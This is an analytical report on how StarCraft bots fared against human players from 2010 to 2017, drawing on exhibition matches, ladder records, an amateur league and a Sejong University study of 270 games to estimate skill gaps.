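A Korean professional, Seo Ji-hoon, also played a "demo game" at the CIG conference in 2011, probably a show match against people. TU Dortmund's *10 Bots* (2011) mentions the game alongside the results of the bot tournament, but the conference website, CIG 2011 (2011), had announced a display of his skills and a match of one player against three, with no mention of bots.

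### Bakuryu's zerglings

Skynet won the AIIDE contest again in 2012 and then faced Mike Lange, known as Bakuryu. He held an A− rating on ICCup and was one of the best Zerg players outside Korea. Ontañón and colleagues considered him much stronger than Vinyals, the previous year's opponent.

In the first game, Bakuryu sent a few zerglings into Skynet's base and ran them around inside it. Skynet's zealots and half of its workers chased them without catching them. Meanwhile, the zerglings killed several workers, and Bakuryu had time to set up an expansion and build mutalisks, which destroyed Skynet's army.

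The trick is hard to program against partly because chasing an intruder is usually sensible. Churchill (2013) points out in *2013 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition Report* that the harm may appear only five minutes or more later, when the flying units attack. To stop the chase in time, a bot would have to connect a few zerglings in its base with an army its opponent hasn't built yet. A person in Skynet's place would soon have noticed that something was wrong.

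In the second game, Bakuryu kept Skynet on one base by stationing zerglings where it would have expanded. Skynet built several dark templar and sent them with dragoons and zealots to attack Bakuryu's expansion, which was heavily defended. Skynet lost its army almost at once, and the zerglings destroyed its base.

Bakuryu also arranged his buildings as a maze in front of three sunken colonies, Zerg structures that attack ground units. Churchill thought that Skynet's large group of zealots would normally have destroyed three colonies easily, but most of the zealots died on the way through the maze. Bots could not build such defences well or judge whether an attack on them would work.

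Churchill concluded that a bot could beat an amateur in a single game by surprise, but over a best-of-seven match people would find and exploit its habits. He expected the best professionals to stay ahead for at least another five to ten years.

There was probably no match in 2013, because Churchill still uses Bakuryu's games in his report on that year's contest to show how bots fare against people, and he mentions nothing newer. Matches took place in 2014, and Churchill refers to recordings of them in his history of the contests, but he does not name the human or give a score. The human very likely won that year too, because a bot's victory over an expert would have been the first in public, and the organisers' account of the next contest, AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2015), does not mention one.

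### Seven games against Djem5

The 2015 event is more informative because one expert played three quite different bots. Djem5 was a Russian Protoss player who had played StarCraft since 2003 and had recently won several top tournaments outside Korea, including the Team Liquid Legacy Cup. He played a best-of-five match against tscmoo, the contest's winner, and best-of-three matches against ZZZKBot and UAlbertaBot. He won all seven games.

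Tscmoo opened the first game by placing sunken colonies at its expansion. Djem5's zealots ran past them into the main base and killed the workers there, which ruined the bot's economy. The organisers thought most bots in Djem5's position would have stopped to attack the colonies first.

In the second game, tscmoo again had only fixed defences several minutes in, and Djem5 broke through them with zealots upgraded to move faster. This loss was partly the organiser's fault. Tscmoo normally saved the result of each game and changed its strategy after a defeat, but the organiser had forgotten to copy the saved data across, so the bot had no record of the first game.

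The third game lasted longer. Tscmoo built three bases and a large army of hydralisks, which are ranged ground units. Djem5 saw that one expansion was well defended, so he attacked the third base instead and destroyed it before the hydralisks could stop him. Tscmoo used a combat simulation to avoid battles it would lose, but whenever the simulation predicted a defeat, the hydralisks fled in different directions, which left the army much weaker than if it had stayed together. Djem5 destroyed the third base again and then broke through with a mixed army that included high templar, whose psionic storms damage every unit in an area.

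ZZZKBot opened with its usual four-pool rush. Djem5 sent out a worker early, saw the rush coming and built photon cannons, which are Protoss defensive towers, at his expansion. ZZZKBot had no combat simulation and sent one wave of zerglings after another into the cannons. Djem5 then needed only a few units to destroy its base. The second game went the same way.

UAlbertaBot drew Protoss in its first game, and both sides began with zealots. Djem5 built them as quickly as the bot did, so its combat simulator kept it advancing and retreating outside his base. He lined up his zealots as a wall with dragoons behind them. UAlbertaBot ordered its own zealots to attack the dragoons, but they couldn't get through the wall. StarCraft's path-finding ignores units standing in the way, so the zealots moved erratically and several died. Djem5 counter-attacked and won.

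In the other game, UAlbertaBot played Terran and rushed with marines, a poor choice against Protoss. Djem5 had upgraded his dragoons to shoot farther. The simulator did not account for this upgrade, so the marines repeatedly came too close and died without achieving anything.

The organisers admitted that the format was somewhat unfair to the bots, whose programmers had designed them for a tournament of thousands of games. Risky strategies can work well in such a tournament, and a programmer preparing for a short match might have chosen something safer. But the format explains only some of the defeats. Tscmoo's scattered retreat and the missing upgrade in UAlbertaBot's simulator were faults in how the bots fought, and a more cautious opening wouldn't have fixed them.

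A less formal test the same year had a similar result. *StarCraft AI Competition* (Farooq, Oh and colleagues, 2016) describes games between most of the bots in the 2015 CIG contest and In-Suk Oh, a contest organiser and former StarCraft II professional. Oh easily stopped ZZZKBot's rush. He also beat tscmoo easily, because he scouted the buildings it needed for flying units and prepared for them, while the bot stuck to its original plan. Overkill, the third-placed bot, had the same problem. Farooq and colleagues don't say how many games Oh played, and his professional career was in a different StarCraft game from the one the bots played, so this adds only a little to Djem5's results.

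### Song Byung-gu's 27 minutes

Early in 2017, Sejong University in Seoul announced a match between bots and people for 30 March. According to Yoon (2017), in *AI to take humans in StarCraft*, the university planned to invite players of moderate skill as well as professionals. Kim Kyung-joong, the professor in charge, didn't expect the bots to beat top professionals, and he wanted opponents at a range of levels. He pointed out that Go programs had also improved gradually before they could beat the best players.

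The university eventually held a match on 31 October. Song Byung-gu (Stork), a 29-year-old who had been a world champion in 2007, played one game each against Sejong's own MJ bot, ZZZKBot, tscmoo and Facebook's CherryPi, and won all four. The games lasted 27 minutes in total, with the shortest taking four and a half minutes and the longest ten and a half (Tyson, 2017, *Humans still reign supreme in StarCraft gaming*). Tscmoo lost despite reaching 19,000 actions per minute.

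The first game, against MJ bot, was the longest. In *AI still has long way to go*, Lee quotes Song as saying that he took longer to win because he had been nervous beforehand. Song was also surprised by how well MJ bot prepared for his attacks. In general, though, he found the bots' styles stereotyped and their combat decisions weak. He added that few organisations were working seriously on the problem, and he thought that people might start to lose within three or four years if large technology companies put more effort into it.

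Song beat some of the year's best bots, but his opponents weren't the top four. ZZZKBot won the 2017 AIIDE contest with 83.11% of its games, and CherryPi came sixth with 69.08%, according to Čertický and colleagues. PurpleWave and Iron finished less than two percentage points behind ZZZKBot but didn't play Song. He did play tscmoo, which wasn't in the top eight. By then ZZZKBot learned from earlier games which strategy to choose, but it played Song only once, so it couldn't adapt to him this way.

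It is unclear whether any of the moderate players in the original plan played that day. Song's games begin about an hour and 50 minutes into a video that Tyson thought covered the whole event, so others could have played first, but neither Tyson nor Lee describes such games. Kim told Lee that his team had tested MJ bot against 20 people before the event and that it lost most of the games. It presumably won a few, but those wins are hard to interpret without knowing the players' levels.

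### Overmind's one win

The only reported victory of a bot over an expert in these years happened in private, before the first contest. Huang, a member of the Berkeley team, describes it in *Skynet meets the Swarm* (2011). Three days before the team had to submit Overmind, Vinyals played Terran against it. He used goliaths, armoured walkers that can shoot at aircraft, to keep Overmind's mutalisks away. When he moved the goliaths slightly out of position for a few seconds, the mutalisks flew through the gap and killed his workers before the goliaths could return. With his income gone, Vinyals tried a last attack on the Zerg base, lost his goliaths to its defences and conceded.

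The win was Overmind's first against Vinyals after dozens of test matches. If "dozens" means about 36, the bot had won less than 3% of its games against him up to that point. The team kept improving the bot between matches, so the final version was presumably stronger than that rate suggests, but Huang doesn't say how later games went.

Vinyals may also not have been playing purely to win. After the game, Dan Klein, the team's adviser, crossed out one of 20 test scenarios on a whiteboard and said the bot could now beat goliaths. This suggests the team was testing Overmind against one type of army at a time. A player helping with such a test has less freedom to attack the bot where it is weakest.

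The press gave the game much more weight. Huang's article opened with it and covered the dozens of earlier matches in one sentence. PC Gamer's *University developed StarCraft AI defeats pro players* then described one opponent as several and presented a practice game as proof that Overmind could beat seasoned players. It quoted Huang's description of the final minutes without mentioning the earlier matches, and added that the bot led its army to victory "almost every time". That fits Overmind's record against other bots, but Vinyals had won nearly all of his games against it. He had also beaten krasi0 in public three months before Huang's article.

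The word "pro" was less of an exaggeration. Ontañón et al. and Buro and Churchill both called Vinyals a former professional, and Huang wrote that he had been number one in Spain and among the top 16 in Europe. But he had played at the World Cyber Games nine years earlier, and he had never been one of the Korean stars with six-figure contracts whom Huang also mentions, so readers who took "pro players" to mean people like Song would have been badly misled.

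Overmind could have played Vinyals again in 2011, when he faced the winner of the contest, but it did not enter because of its weakness against early rushes and the new rule on publishing code. Berkeley students instead entered a Terran bot called Undermind, which came seventh, according to Churchill and colleagues. Overmind's weakness also makes its private win over Vinyals weaker evidence of its skill, because he had let it survive until it had its mutalisks. An expert who knew the bot could have attacked before then.

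### How much a few short matches can show

A single short match is weak evidence, because a bot as good as its opponent would lose a best-of-three match 2–0 a quarter of the time. But humans won all 15 games in the public matches with known scores. If the two sides were equal, that would happen about once in 33,000 attempts.

For a rough estimate of the skill gap, suppose every bot had the same chance *p* of winning each game against any of these opponents. The chance of 15 defeats in a row is then (1 − *p*)¹⁵, which falls below 5% once *p* is above about 18%. By the Elo formula, an 18% win rate corresponds to a gap of roughly 260 points. A smaller gap is therefore unlikely, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much larger it was. For comparison, Skynet was about 325 points ahead of UAlbertaBot in 2011.

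The way the games went suggests that the real gap was far larger than 260 points. A bot came close to winning only one of the 15 games, against a player who was out of practice and had picked his race at random. Most of the others were one-sided, and the humans often won by exploiting a mistake that the bot kept repeating until the game ended.

Learning between games can't explain all of these results either. People get better against a bot as they come to know it, and a longer match gives them more time to learn. But Song played each bot only once and won every game, even though a single game should have helped a bot with a surprising strategy. He may have studied the bots beforehand, but neither Lee nor Tyson says whether he did.

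The choice of bots is a more serious problem, because organisers mostly picked those that had done best against other bots. ZZZKBot is an example of how poorly this could predict success against people. A lower-ranked bot with fewer obvious habits might have given Djem5 more trouble. It's harder to believe that a bot beat an expert in public unnoticed, given how much attention a single private win received.

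The matches are also a very poor measure of progress. The top three bots of 2014 fell to seventh, sixth and tenth place in 2015, so the field had become much stronger in a year, yet Djem5 still won every game. An expert like Bakuryu would probably have beaten most C-ranked human players 2–0 as well. A bot could therefore have improved from beginner to good amateur without winning an exhibition game, and only matches against weaker players could have shown the improvement.

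## How did bots rank among amateur players?

The best early record of a bot against amateurs comes from EISBot, which played 100 games on the ICCup ladder in 2010. Weber and colleagues report that it won 37 of them and ranked 33,639th out of 65,646, above 48% of the ladder.

### EISBot's games on ICCup

EISBot had played people before. An undated news report, Tom's Hardware's *UCSC Students Creating Killer StarCraft Bot*, put its win rate against humans at 20% and quoted Weber as saying it had already faced players from over 30 countries. Expressive Intelligence Studio's *EISBot Shows Potential Versus Human Players* (2010) described a version that used only one opening, which the player NonY had recently made famous. The bot built ranged Protoss units as fast as possible and used them to harass the opponent, attacking and then retreating. To its developer's surprise, this version won over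 30% of 40 games on ICCup.

EISBot played the 100-game test using the full design described earlier, which could change its goals during a game. Its results varied considerably with the opponent's race.

| Opponent's race | Won | Lost | Win rate | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 10 | 23 | 30% | −145 |
| Terran | 8 | 21 | 28% | −168 |
| Zerg | 19 | 19 | 50% | 0 |
| All | 37 | 63 | 37% | −92 |

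The last column shows the result of applying the Elo formula to each record. Overall, EISBot was about 92 points weaker than its average opponent. But with only a hundred games, a bot with a true win rate anywhere from about 28% to 47% could plausibly have produced this record, so the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 160 points.

It is also unclear whether the full design did better than the single rush. A bot that wins 37% of its games in the long run could easily win only a little over 30% of 40 games by chance. EISBot's ability to react to surprises may have helped it against people, but these two tests can't show that it did.

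EISBot's results against Terran illustrate how poorly a bot's record against the built-in AI predicts its performance against people. On the same map, it won 95% of its games against the built-in Terran AI but 28% against human Terrans, its worst result.

Weber and colleagues saw the clearest signs of adaptation when people played EISBot more than once. Two players who had beaten the bot lost their next game against it, whereas people usually improve once they know a bot's habits. But a bot that wins 37% of its games will win some rematches without adapting, so two cases are weak evidence.

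All 100 games were played on Tau Cross, a three-player map without ramps. The map suited EISBot, which had no good way of moving units as a group and did worse where they had to use ramps. Against the built-in AI, it won 77% of its games on Tau Cross but only 58% on Andromeda, where the ramps are easy to defend and the bases are far apart. It still won 75% on Python, which also has ramps, so the choice of map probably helped only somewhat.

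The opponents weren't a random sample of ICCup players either. Weber told the press that it was easy to find people interested in playing EISBot, which suggests that at least some of them knew they were facing a program. This could have hurt or helped the bot's results, since those players might have looked for a weakness to exploit or just experimented.

### What "above 48%" means

The rank is harder to interpret than the win rate because many of the ranked accounts may have belonged to people who hardly played. New players started with 1,000 points, and EISBot had 1,182 after its 100 games. That put it only 816 places below the middle of the ladder, so about half of all accounts probably had fewer than roughly 1,200 points, which is very close to the starting score. By comparison, the leader of a February 2011 ladder on ICCup finished with 9,594 points, according to Liquipedia.

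A ladder for Age of Empires, another strategy game, illustrates how this can happen. In the forum post *RM 1v1 ladder*, a user counted about 15,000 of the ladder's 29,200 accounts between 1,500 and 1,600 points, and attributed this to the many people who sign up, lose a few games and stop playing. As a result, a rating of 1,600 put a player above 70% of accounts. ICCup may have had a smaller share of such accounts, but any account that stayed at 1,000 points would have ranked below EISBot.

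EISBot rose above 1,000 points even though it lost most of its games. It gained 182 points from 37 wins and 63 losses, so it must have gained at least 1.7 times as many points from an average win as it lost from an average defeat. This may be partly because it beat higher-ranked opponents and partly because ICCup points built up with games played.

If EISBot had been as strong as the typical person playing on ICCup, it should have won about half of its games against typical opponents. A bot with an even chance in each game would win 37 or fewer out of 100 less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the people who were playing were stronger than the middle of the ranking table. Some may have been much stronger than their rank suggested, because good players opened extra accounts under other names. GosuGamers' *ft act and Korea crowned ladder kings* credited a forum thread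 with helping to identify such accounts among the leaders of an earlier season.

The win rate is therefore the better guide. By that measure, EISBot was somewhat weaker than the active players it met, many of whom were probably ranked around D themselves. That puts it near the bottom of the competitive amateurs on the scale used here.

Weber kept developing the bot for another two years. His 2012 dissertation at the Expressive Intelligence Studio, *Integrating Learning in a Multi-Scale Agent*, describes a version that estimated the positions of unseen enemy units, used machine learning to anticipate an opponent's strategy, and drew on examples of human play to choose its own. The dissertation reports that EISBot performed at the level of a "competitive amateur player" in a new evaluation against people. That label covers everyone from D to C here, so it is consistent with the 2010 result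 but doesn't show how much the bot had improved.

EISBot wasn't the best bot of its time. Skynet or UAlbertaBot might have ranked higher on ICCup, but neither has a comparable ladder record.

### An amateur against Overmind

After the 2010 AIIDE contest, the gaming site Kotaku claimed that most casual StarCraft players could not beat the bots. Weber, who organised the contest, tested this by playing the winner of each of its four tournaments. In Expressive Intelligence Studio's *Man vs Bot*, he calls himself a hardcore player but nowhere near professional level.

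Weber beat Overmind, the winner of the complete-game tournament, 3–0, playing a different race each time.

He had the most trouble as Terran. He planned to carry vultures, which are fast ground vehicles, into the enemy base by air, but he made several mistakes, including leaving a gap in the wall meant to protect his own base. Once Overmind had its mutalisks, it attacked him relentlessly, and it took him a while to deal with its expansions, but he eventually won.

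The other two games exposed Overmind's weakness against early attacks. As Protoss, Weber attacked early with zealots. Overmind had scouted early but still built its spawning pool fairly late, so it had too few zerglings to defend itself when the zealots arrived. As Zerg, he beat it with zerglings upgraded to run faster, while Overmind was trying to reach more advanced units too quickly.

MimicBot gave Weber a closer match in the simplified game without the fog of war. It won the first game because it controlled its dragoons better than he did. Weber won the second by exploiting the way it copied him. He built only zealots, which require no gas, and ended up with slightly more of them than the bot. He also won the third game, making the score 2–1, and said the match had been surprisingly difficult. He lost one of the two combat-only contests.

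Weber concluded that people were still ahead "even at an amateur level". His games support this for a keen amateur, but they don't refute Kotaku's claim about casual players. Weber practised seriously, had written a bot himself and had just run the tournament in which Overmind played. Three games are also a small sample, although the way Overmind lost two of them suggests that an early attack would have worked again.

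The organisers of the 2010 contest also said that less experienced players had done worse against the top bot. This fits Kotaku's claim better than Weber's conclusion, but the organisers' remark doesn't include scores or skill levels, so it doesn't settle the matter. Both accounts could be true if Overmind could beat many casual players but still lose to a competitive amateur who attacked early.

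### The 2016 league for D and C players

In March 2016, Martin Rooijackers, who wrote LetaBot, invited bots and amateurs to play in the same competition in *(D/C rank) man vs machine TeamLeague*. He accepted only people who had never reached C+ on ICCup, partly to "give the bots a chance to win". He turned down one player whose highest rank had been C, considering him too strong because he could now reach B−.

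Nine human teams with 22 players signed up. Five of the players had a best rank of D, three D+, nine C− and five C. Rooijackers also registered three teams of bots, whose members included Iron and Tyr. Bots played under the fog of war but had no limit on how fast they could give commands.

Each team had up to four players. The winner of each game stayed on, and the losing team sent in someone who hadn't played yet, until one team ran out of players. A team left the league after losing two matches. People and bots were in the same bracket, so some people who had joined to play a bot faced other people in the first round.

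The surviving results come from the league's forum thread, where Rooijackers and the players reported games as they went along. These reports are firsthand but don't provide a complete table.

- Tyr beat mpasteven, a D-ranked player who had entered alone. He had last played somewhat seriously in 2004 and had only recently come back to the game.
- A Zerg bot apparently beat neustadt, who was ranked C−. His teammate fischei, ranked C, then beat the same bot.
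- Artanis, also ranked C, played a whole team of bots without needing any of his teammates. He very likely won every game, because his team had the job of uploading the recordings, which was the winner's duty.

The second of these matches best shows what a bot could do at this level. Another entrant, who watched the recordings, was impressed by how the bot dodged psionic storms and destroyed neustadt's expansion. But fischei had watched that game too, and he attacked with upgraded zealots from four gateways, the buildings that produce them. The bot could see the gateways but kept spending on new bases. It gave over 4,000 commands a minute, compared with fischei's 175, yet some of its zerglings got stuck behind walls they could have run through.

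Bots had trouble building their own walls, too. In another game, the Terran bot krasi0 left a gap between two buildings that was one unit too wide, and a zealot walked through it. Rooijackers also said that top bots could by then defend against an attack by the opponent's first workers, but that some others still lost to it.

No bot team reached the final, which two human teams finished in March 2017, almost a year after the league began. This doesn't show that every bot was weaker than the average entrant. Rooijackers thought LetaBot was unlikely to beat a whole human team on its own, but that would have taken four wins in a row, which a bot with an even chance in each game would achieve on average only once in 16 attempts. Missed appointments and forfeits also decided some matches, so the final standings are a poor measure of skill.

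The individual games are more useful, although there are too few to estimate a win rate. They suggest that a 2016 bot could beat a D player and sometimes a C− player, but usually lost to C players. This is approximate because the range from D to C is wide. Liquipedia's *Amateur TeamLeague* describes a "huge skill gap" among players in a 2015 league with nearly the same limit, where the organiser used tiered matches to compensate.

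### About D+, for the first few games

Around the time the league started, members of the bot community estimated on forums that the best bots played at about D+. They thought this held only for the first couple of games, after which a human usually found out how to exploit the bot. None of the bots active then had earned a rank on ICCup, so the estimate rested on impressions from informal games.

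It agrees fairly well with the scattered league results, and with Scott's view that bots could beat average players only once. After a few games, a D player may be able to beat a bot that was stronger at first. A single rank doesn't describe such a bot very well, because its level depends on how many times its opponent has played it.

A bot could also seem strong or weak depending on how the human opened the game. One player lost badly to Killerbot, a Zerg bot, after expanding early as Protoss or Terran, but found that it couldn't stop a simple early attack with dragoons.

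D+ is only one step above D, roughly EISBot's rank in 2010, but comparing the two ranks doesn't show how much bots improved. The D+ is a guess about the best bots, while the D comes from 100 games by a single bot that wasn't the best. ICCup also changed its ranks in between. Cele, a player in the 2016 league, listed his best rank as C− under the old system and C under the new one. If the best bots were D+ by the new standard, they might have been only D by the old one.

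Programmers also had little reason to prepare their bots for people. Nobody in the 2016 discussions knew of a bot designed specifically to beat humans. Even the bots with several build orders had learned to choose among them by playing other bots. *Performance Evaluation Gaps* (2018), which tested bots against 45 human players, argues that contests between bots may be a poor way to develop programs that can compete with people.

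## What did a controlled study with 45 players find?

The most systematic test of the older bots against people came from Sejong University, which also hosted Song Byung-gu's match. *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reports 270 games between 45 people and 18 leading bots from the AIIDE contests of 2011 to 2015. The bots won 33 games (12%) and lost 237.

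The Sejong study covered five years of bots and sorted the players by skill before they played. EISBot had by then played almost as many games against people (250, according to Kim and colleagues), but it was a single bot playing whoever it met on ICCup.

### Choosing the bots and grading the players

The researchers took the top three bots from each year's contest and added the next three from 2015. These 18 bots were versions of only nine programs. Skynet, UAlbertaBot and AIUR took the top three places every year from 2011 to 2013, and new versions of UAlbertaBot and AIUR finished in the top six in 2015. Eleven of the 18 bots came from these three programs, so the study covers less variety than it would with 18 separate programs.

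Nobody had time to play all 18 bots, so each person played one game against each of six, with a five-minute break between games. Each bot played five novices, five medium players and five experts, for a total of 90 games per skill group.

The researchers graded people in one of three ways:

- **Battle.net record.** A player who had won at least 70% of their games counted as an expert, one between 50% and 70% as medium, and anyone at 50% or below as a novice. This settled 12 cases.
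- **Professional licence or training.** Three players held a semi-professional licence and one had been a trainee on a professional team. All four counted as experts.
- **Test game.** The other 29 played one game against a licensed member of the research team, who set up particular situations and watched how they responded.

The licence was hard to earn. According to Liquipedia's *Courage Tournament*, amateurs competed in brackets of 64 to 128 players, and the winner of each bracket received a licence to play in official Korean matches. But only four of the 15 experts had a licence or professional training. Eight more qualified through their Battle.net records, which are weaker evidence because a player can win 70% of games by choosing weak opponents. The expert group therefore probably included some strong competitive amateurs as well as experts in the sense used here.

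"Novice" is also a little misleading. Most of the novices had played between 100 and 300 games, which makes them casual players rather than beginners. Most people in the other two groups had played more than 500.

### Results for each skill group

The bots won more than a quarter of their games against novices but only one game against an expert. The table shows each record as an Elo gap with a 95% uncertainty range.

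| Opponents | Bots won | Win rate | 95% range | Elo gap | Range of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 25 of 90 | 28% | 19% to 38% | −166 | −250 to −80 |
| Medium players | 7 of 90 | 8% | 3% to 15% | −430 | −590 to −300 |
| Experts | 1 of 90 | 1% | 0.03% to 6% | −780 | −1,420 to −480 |

The estimate for experts depends heavily on the one game the bots won. If they had won two, the gap would be about 660 points. The upper end of the range is more useful, because it shows that the bots' true win rate against these experts was probably no higher than 6%. The exhibition matches could only rule out rates above about 18%, although Djem5 and Song were stronger than most of the experts in this study.

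All three ranges are somewhat too narrow because they treat the 90 games in each group as independent. Each group had 15 people who played six games each, so two or three unusually weak novices could have accounted for many of the 25 losses.

The one-game format probably helped the bots, because people usually needed a game or two to find a bot's weaknesses. It did hurt bots that learn between games, since they had no record of their opponent. But people generally learned faster, so the bots would probably have won less than 28% of their games against the same novices in a longer series.

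The result for medium players is hard to reconcile with the evidence from ICCup. EISBot won 37% of its games there in 2010, against players many of whom were probably ranked around D. The organisers' report on the 2015 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition also describes ICCup tests in which tscmoo and krasi0 beat D-ranked players and even some ranked C. Most of the bots in the Sejong study were probably better than EISBot, which came fifth in the 2011 contest, yet they won only 8% of their games against medium players.

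The most likely explanation is that a medium player in this study was considerably better than a D player on ICCup. Kim and colleagues recruited in Korea, and they note that people in their twenties had often played StarCraft as teenagers, when it was extremely popular. An average player from that group could be strong elsewhere. EISBot's ICCup record is closer to the bots' record against the novices, some of whom may have been good enough for the lower ICCup ranks.

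These labels can vary a lot, as a later match at Sejong in 2017 shows. Press reports described only Song's games, but Čertický and colleagues, who include one of the study's authors, report that two weaker players also took part. Each played ZZZKBot, tscmoo and MJ bot once. Sejong had designed MJ bot to beat novice and middle-level players. The novice lost to the first two bots and beat MJ bot, which had a bug that stopped it from finishing the game. The "middle-level" player lost to all three.

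A bot with an 8% chance of winning each game would win three in a row only about once in 2,000 attempts. Either this player was weaker than the study's medium group or the 2017 bots were much stronger than the earlier ones, but three games by one person are too few to tell which.

### Newer bots beat older ones, but people didn't rate them higher

The yearly contests can't show directly whether bots improved, because each bot mainly faces others from its own year. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a tournament between bots from different years. It included 15 of the 18 bots, because the tournament software no longer supported the version of BWAPI that the 2011 bots used. Each pair played 90 games on a pool of ten maps, 9,450 games in total.

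Newer bots did better. Five of the six bots from 2015 took the top five places, with tscmoo in first. IceBot, the 2014 winner, won 87% of its games against the other 2014 bots and 67% against older ones, but only 27% against those from 2015. On average, a bot won 74% of its games against bots from earlier years, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 180 points.

The players didn't see this improvement. After each game they rated the bot from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good") on its overall performance and six other qualities. The average rating for overall performance was highest for the 2013 bots, at 2.9, and lowest for the 2014 bots, at 2.1. Only the ratings for micromanagement rose over the five years, by about 0.09 points a year.

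The ratings also had almost no relation to the tournament results. Kim and colleagues found a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.018 between the two, where 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Tscmoo did well on both measures, but Overkill, another of the top five in the tournament, was near the bottom of the human ratings. People rated Skynet highly, but it did poorly against newer bots.

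Fifteen bots are too few to establish that the two rankings are unrelated. A true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 could easily have produced this result. The ratings were also noisy, because each bot's score came from 15 people who saw it once and could compare it with only five other bots.

People may also have been rating how human the bots seemed rather than how strong they were. Bots that scored well for overall performance nearly always scored well for playing like a human, with a correlation of around 0.9. This might explain Skynet's popularity, since it expanded and built a balanced army before attacking, much as a person would.

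### Was there really "little progress"?

Kim and colleagues conclude that, from a human standpoint, StarCraft bots had made little progress. That fairly describes the ratings, but a bot can become harder to beat without making a better impression, and the study also recorded who won.

People lost 33 of the 270 games, and 45% of those losses, or 15, were to the six bots from 2015. Those bots played 90 games, so they won about 17% of them, while the bots from 2011 to 2014 won 18 of 180, or 10%. In Elo terms, the average person in the study was about 380 points ahead of the older bots and 280 ahead of the 2015 bots.

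This difference is suggestive, but it could be luck. Two equally strong groups of bots would differ by at least this much about one time in nine (z ≈ 1.6). The true change could be anything from a slight decline to a gain of about 230 points. That range includes the 180-point lead that newer bots had over older ones, so bots may have improved as much against people as they did against each other. A good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 17% would have required roughly 400 games with each group of bots.

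The choice of bots probably made the improvement look smaller than it was, because the 2015 group included the bots that finished fourth, fifth and sixth, while the earlier groups contained only the top three. But the 2015 group also included ZZZKBot, whose four-pool rush was most dangerous to someone who had never played against it. If it won several of the 15 games, part of the apparent improvement came from surprise and might have disappeared in a second game.

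In the same year, Čertický and colleagues viewed the bots' progress more favourably, writing that the bots were "indeed getting stronger overall". They gave two reasons. First, old bots left in the contests as benchmarks did worse each year, although this shows only that bots were improving against other bots. Second, expert players who watched recordings thought newer bots played in a more standard way, with plans for the middle and end of the game, while earlier ones had often relied on a single rush.

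Some experts in the Sejong study may have noticed a similar change. They rated the bots' build orders about as highly as their production, although most bot programmers thought bots were strong only at micromanagement. Kim and colleagues attribute this to newer bots having several openings and adjusting them after scouting, but acknowledge that the year-by-year ratings don't show this improvement.

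The results therefore don't show that bots failed to improve against people, but they do show that any improvement by 2015 was too small to make the bots competitive with the medium group. Even if the 2015 bots had earned all seven wins against medium players, they would have won only 23% of their 30 games at that level.

### What the players thought of the bots

At the end of the session, each person rated the general level of the bots from 1 (novice) to 5 (professional). Twenty-five of the 45 chose 2. Six novices chose 3, and one expert chose 4.

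Medium players gave the lowest ratings for individual games, averaging 2.29 across all seven qualities, compared with 2.64 from novices and 2.65 from experts. Kim and colleagues suggest that novices were impressed by bots that played better than they did, while experts judged a bot's potential rather than the result. This explanation is a guess, but it is another reason not to treat the ratings as a measure of strength.

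The bots scored highest for micromanagement, with an average of 3.0, and build orders, with 2.8. They averaged between 2.2 and 2.5 for the other qualities, including decision making and "operation". The questionnaire defined decision making as choosing when to advance or withdraw in battle, and operation as running several bases, the economy and the army together from the middle of the game onward. The bots were thus weakest in the areas that mattered most to the players. Before the games, most players had named decision making or operation as the most important skill for winning, and about 80% of the experts had chosen operation.

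People also explained their ratings in writing, and three licensed players sorted the 1,890 comments into categories. For overall performance, they assigned 870 negative labels and 633 positive ones. Only 270 comments addressed that question, so many must have received several labels, and the totals don't show how many people were dissatisfied. The most common complaint was poor decision making.

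The researchers then looked more closely at comments from people who had rated a bot's decision making 1 or 2. These comments described three main faults.

The first was that bots kept to their original plan after scouting the enemy. They didn't produce units suited to fighting what they had seen, and so lost any advantage they had gained. In-Suk Oh had exploited the same fault to beat tscmoo. One expert in the study said the bots' production "seems to be perfect" but wanted them to adjust their strategy slightly.

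Bots also took too little account of terrain, giving up positions that favoured their own units and fighting where the ground favoured the opponent. A bot that only counts the soldiers on each side would miss the effect of terrain, because the same army can win in an open field and lose at the bottom of a ramp.

The third fault was that bots tried too hard to avoid losses. They would abandon an important position to avoid minor damage, even when holding it would have helped them win the game. Kim and colleagues attribute this to bots judging each battle only by the units they expected to lose in it. A person might accept those losses to protect workers, finish an upgrade or keep a base running. They compare this to Go, where players sacrifice stones to gain something larger elsewhere. Tscmoo had shown the same weakness in its third game against Djem5.

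## Why did faster control not make up for weaker decisions?

Top StarCraft players give up to 600 commands a minute, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. The bot Tscmoo gave 19,000 a minute in 2017 and still lost to Song Byung-gu. Song called some of the bots' reactions "stunning", but thought they lost because their strategy was too cautious.

### Weber's battles with FreScBot

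FreScBot won both battle-only tournaments at the 2010 AIIDE contest. It controlled its units with finite-state machines, sets of rules that switch a unit from one behaviour to another. Weber played FreScBot as well as Overmind and MimicBot, and posted the results on the Expressive Intelligence Studio blog.

| Ground | Units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Dragoons | FreScBot won 2–1 |
| Flat | Mutalisks | FreScBot won 2–0 |
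| Flat | Zealots | FreScBot won 2–1 |
| With terrain | Dragoons | Weber won 1–0 |
| With terrain | Marines and medics | Weber won 1–0 |
| With terrain | Dragoons | Weber won 1–0 |

Weber wrote that the bot's control was too good for him on flat ground, but that he could use the shape of the map to his advantage in the other games. On flat ground, a battle mostly depends on aiming and moving units well. Terrain also makes it important where a player chooses to fight, and a good choice can make up for slower control.

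But these were only 11 games by one person. If terrain made no difference and Weber's five wins fell at random, they would have included all three terrain games about 6% of the time. The units also differed between games, and terrain hardly affects mutalisks because they fly. If Weber played the games in the order he lists them, he had eight games of practice against the bot before the terrain games. The results suggest that speed helped most when there was little to decide, but they don't establish it.

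### How much speed can buy

Extra orders don't produce more shots once a unit is firing as fast as it can. Kiting takes two orders per shot, and a dragoon can fire just over once a second, so it can use about 125 orders a minute. A person giving 600 orders a minute could therefore kite with about five dragoons separately, while a bot would need to give about 3,000 to do the same with 24.

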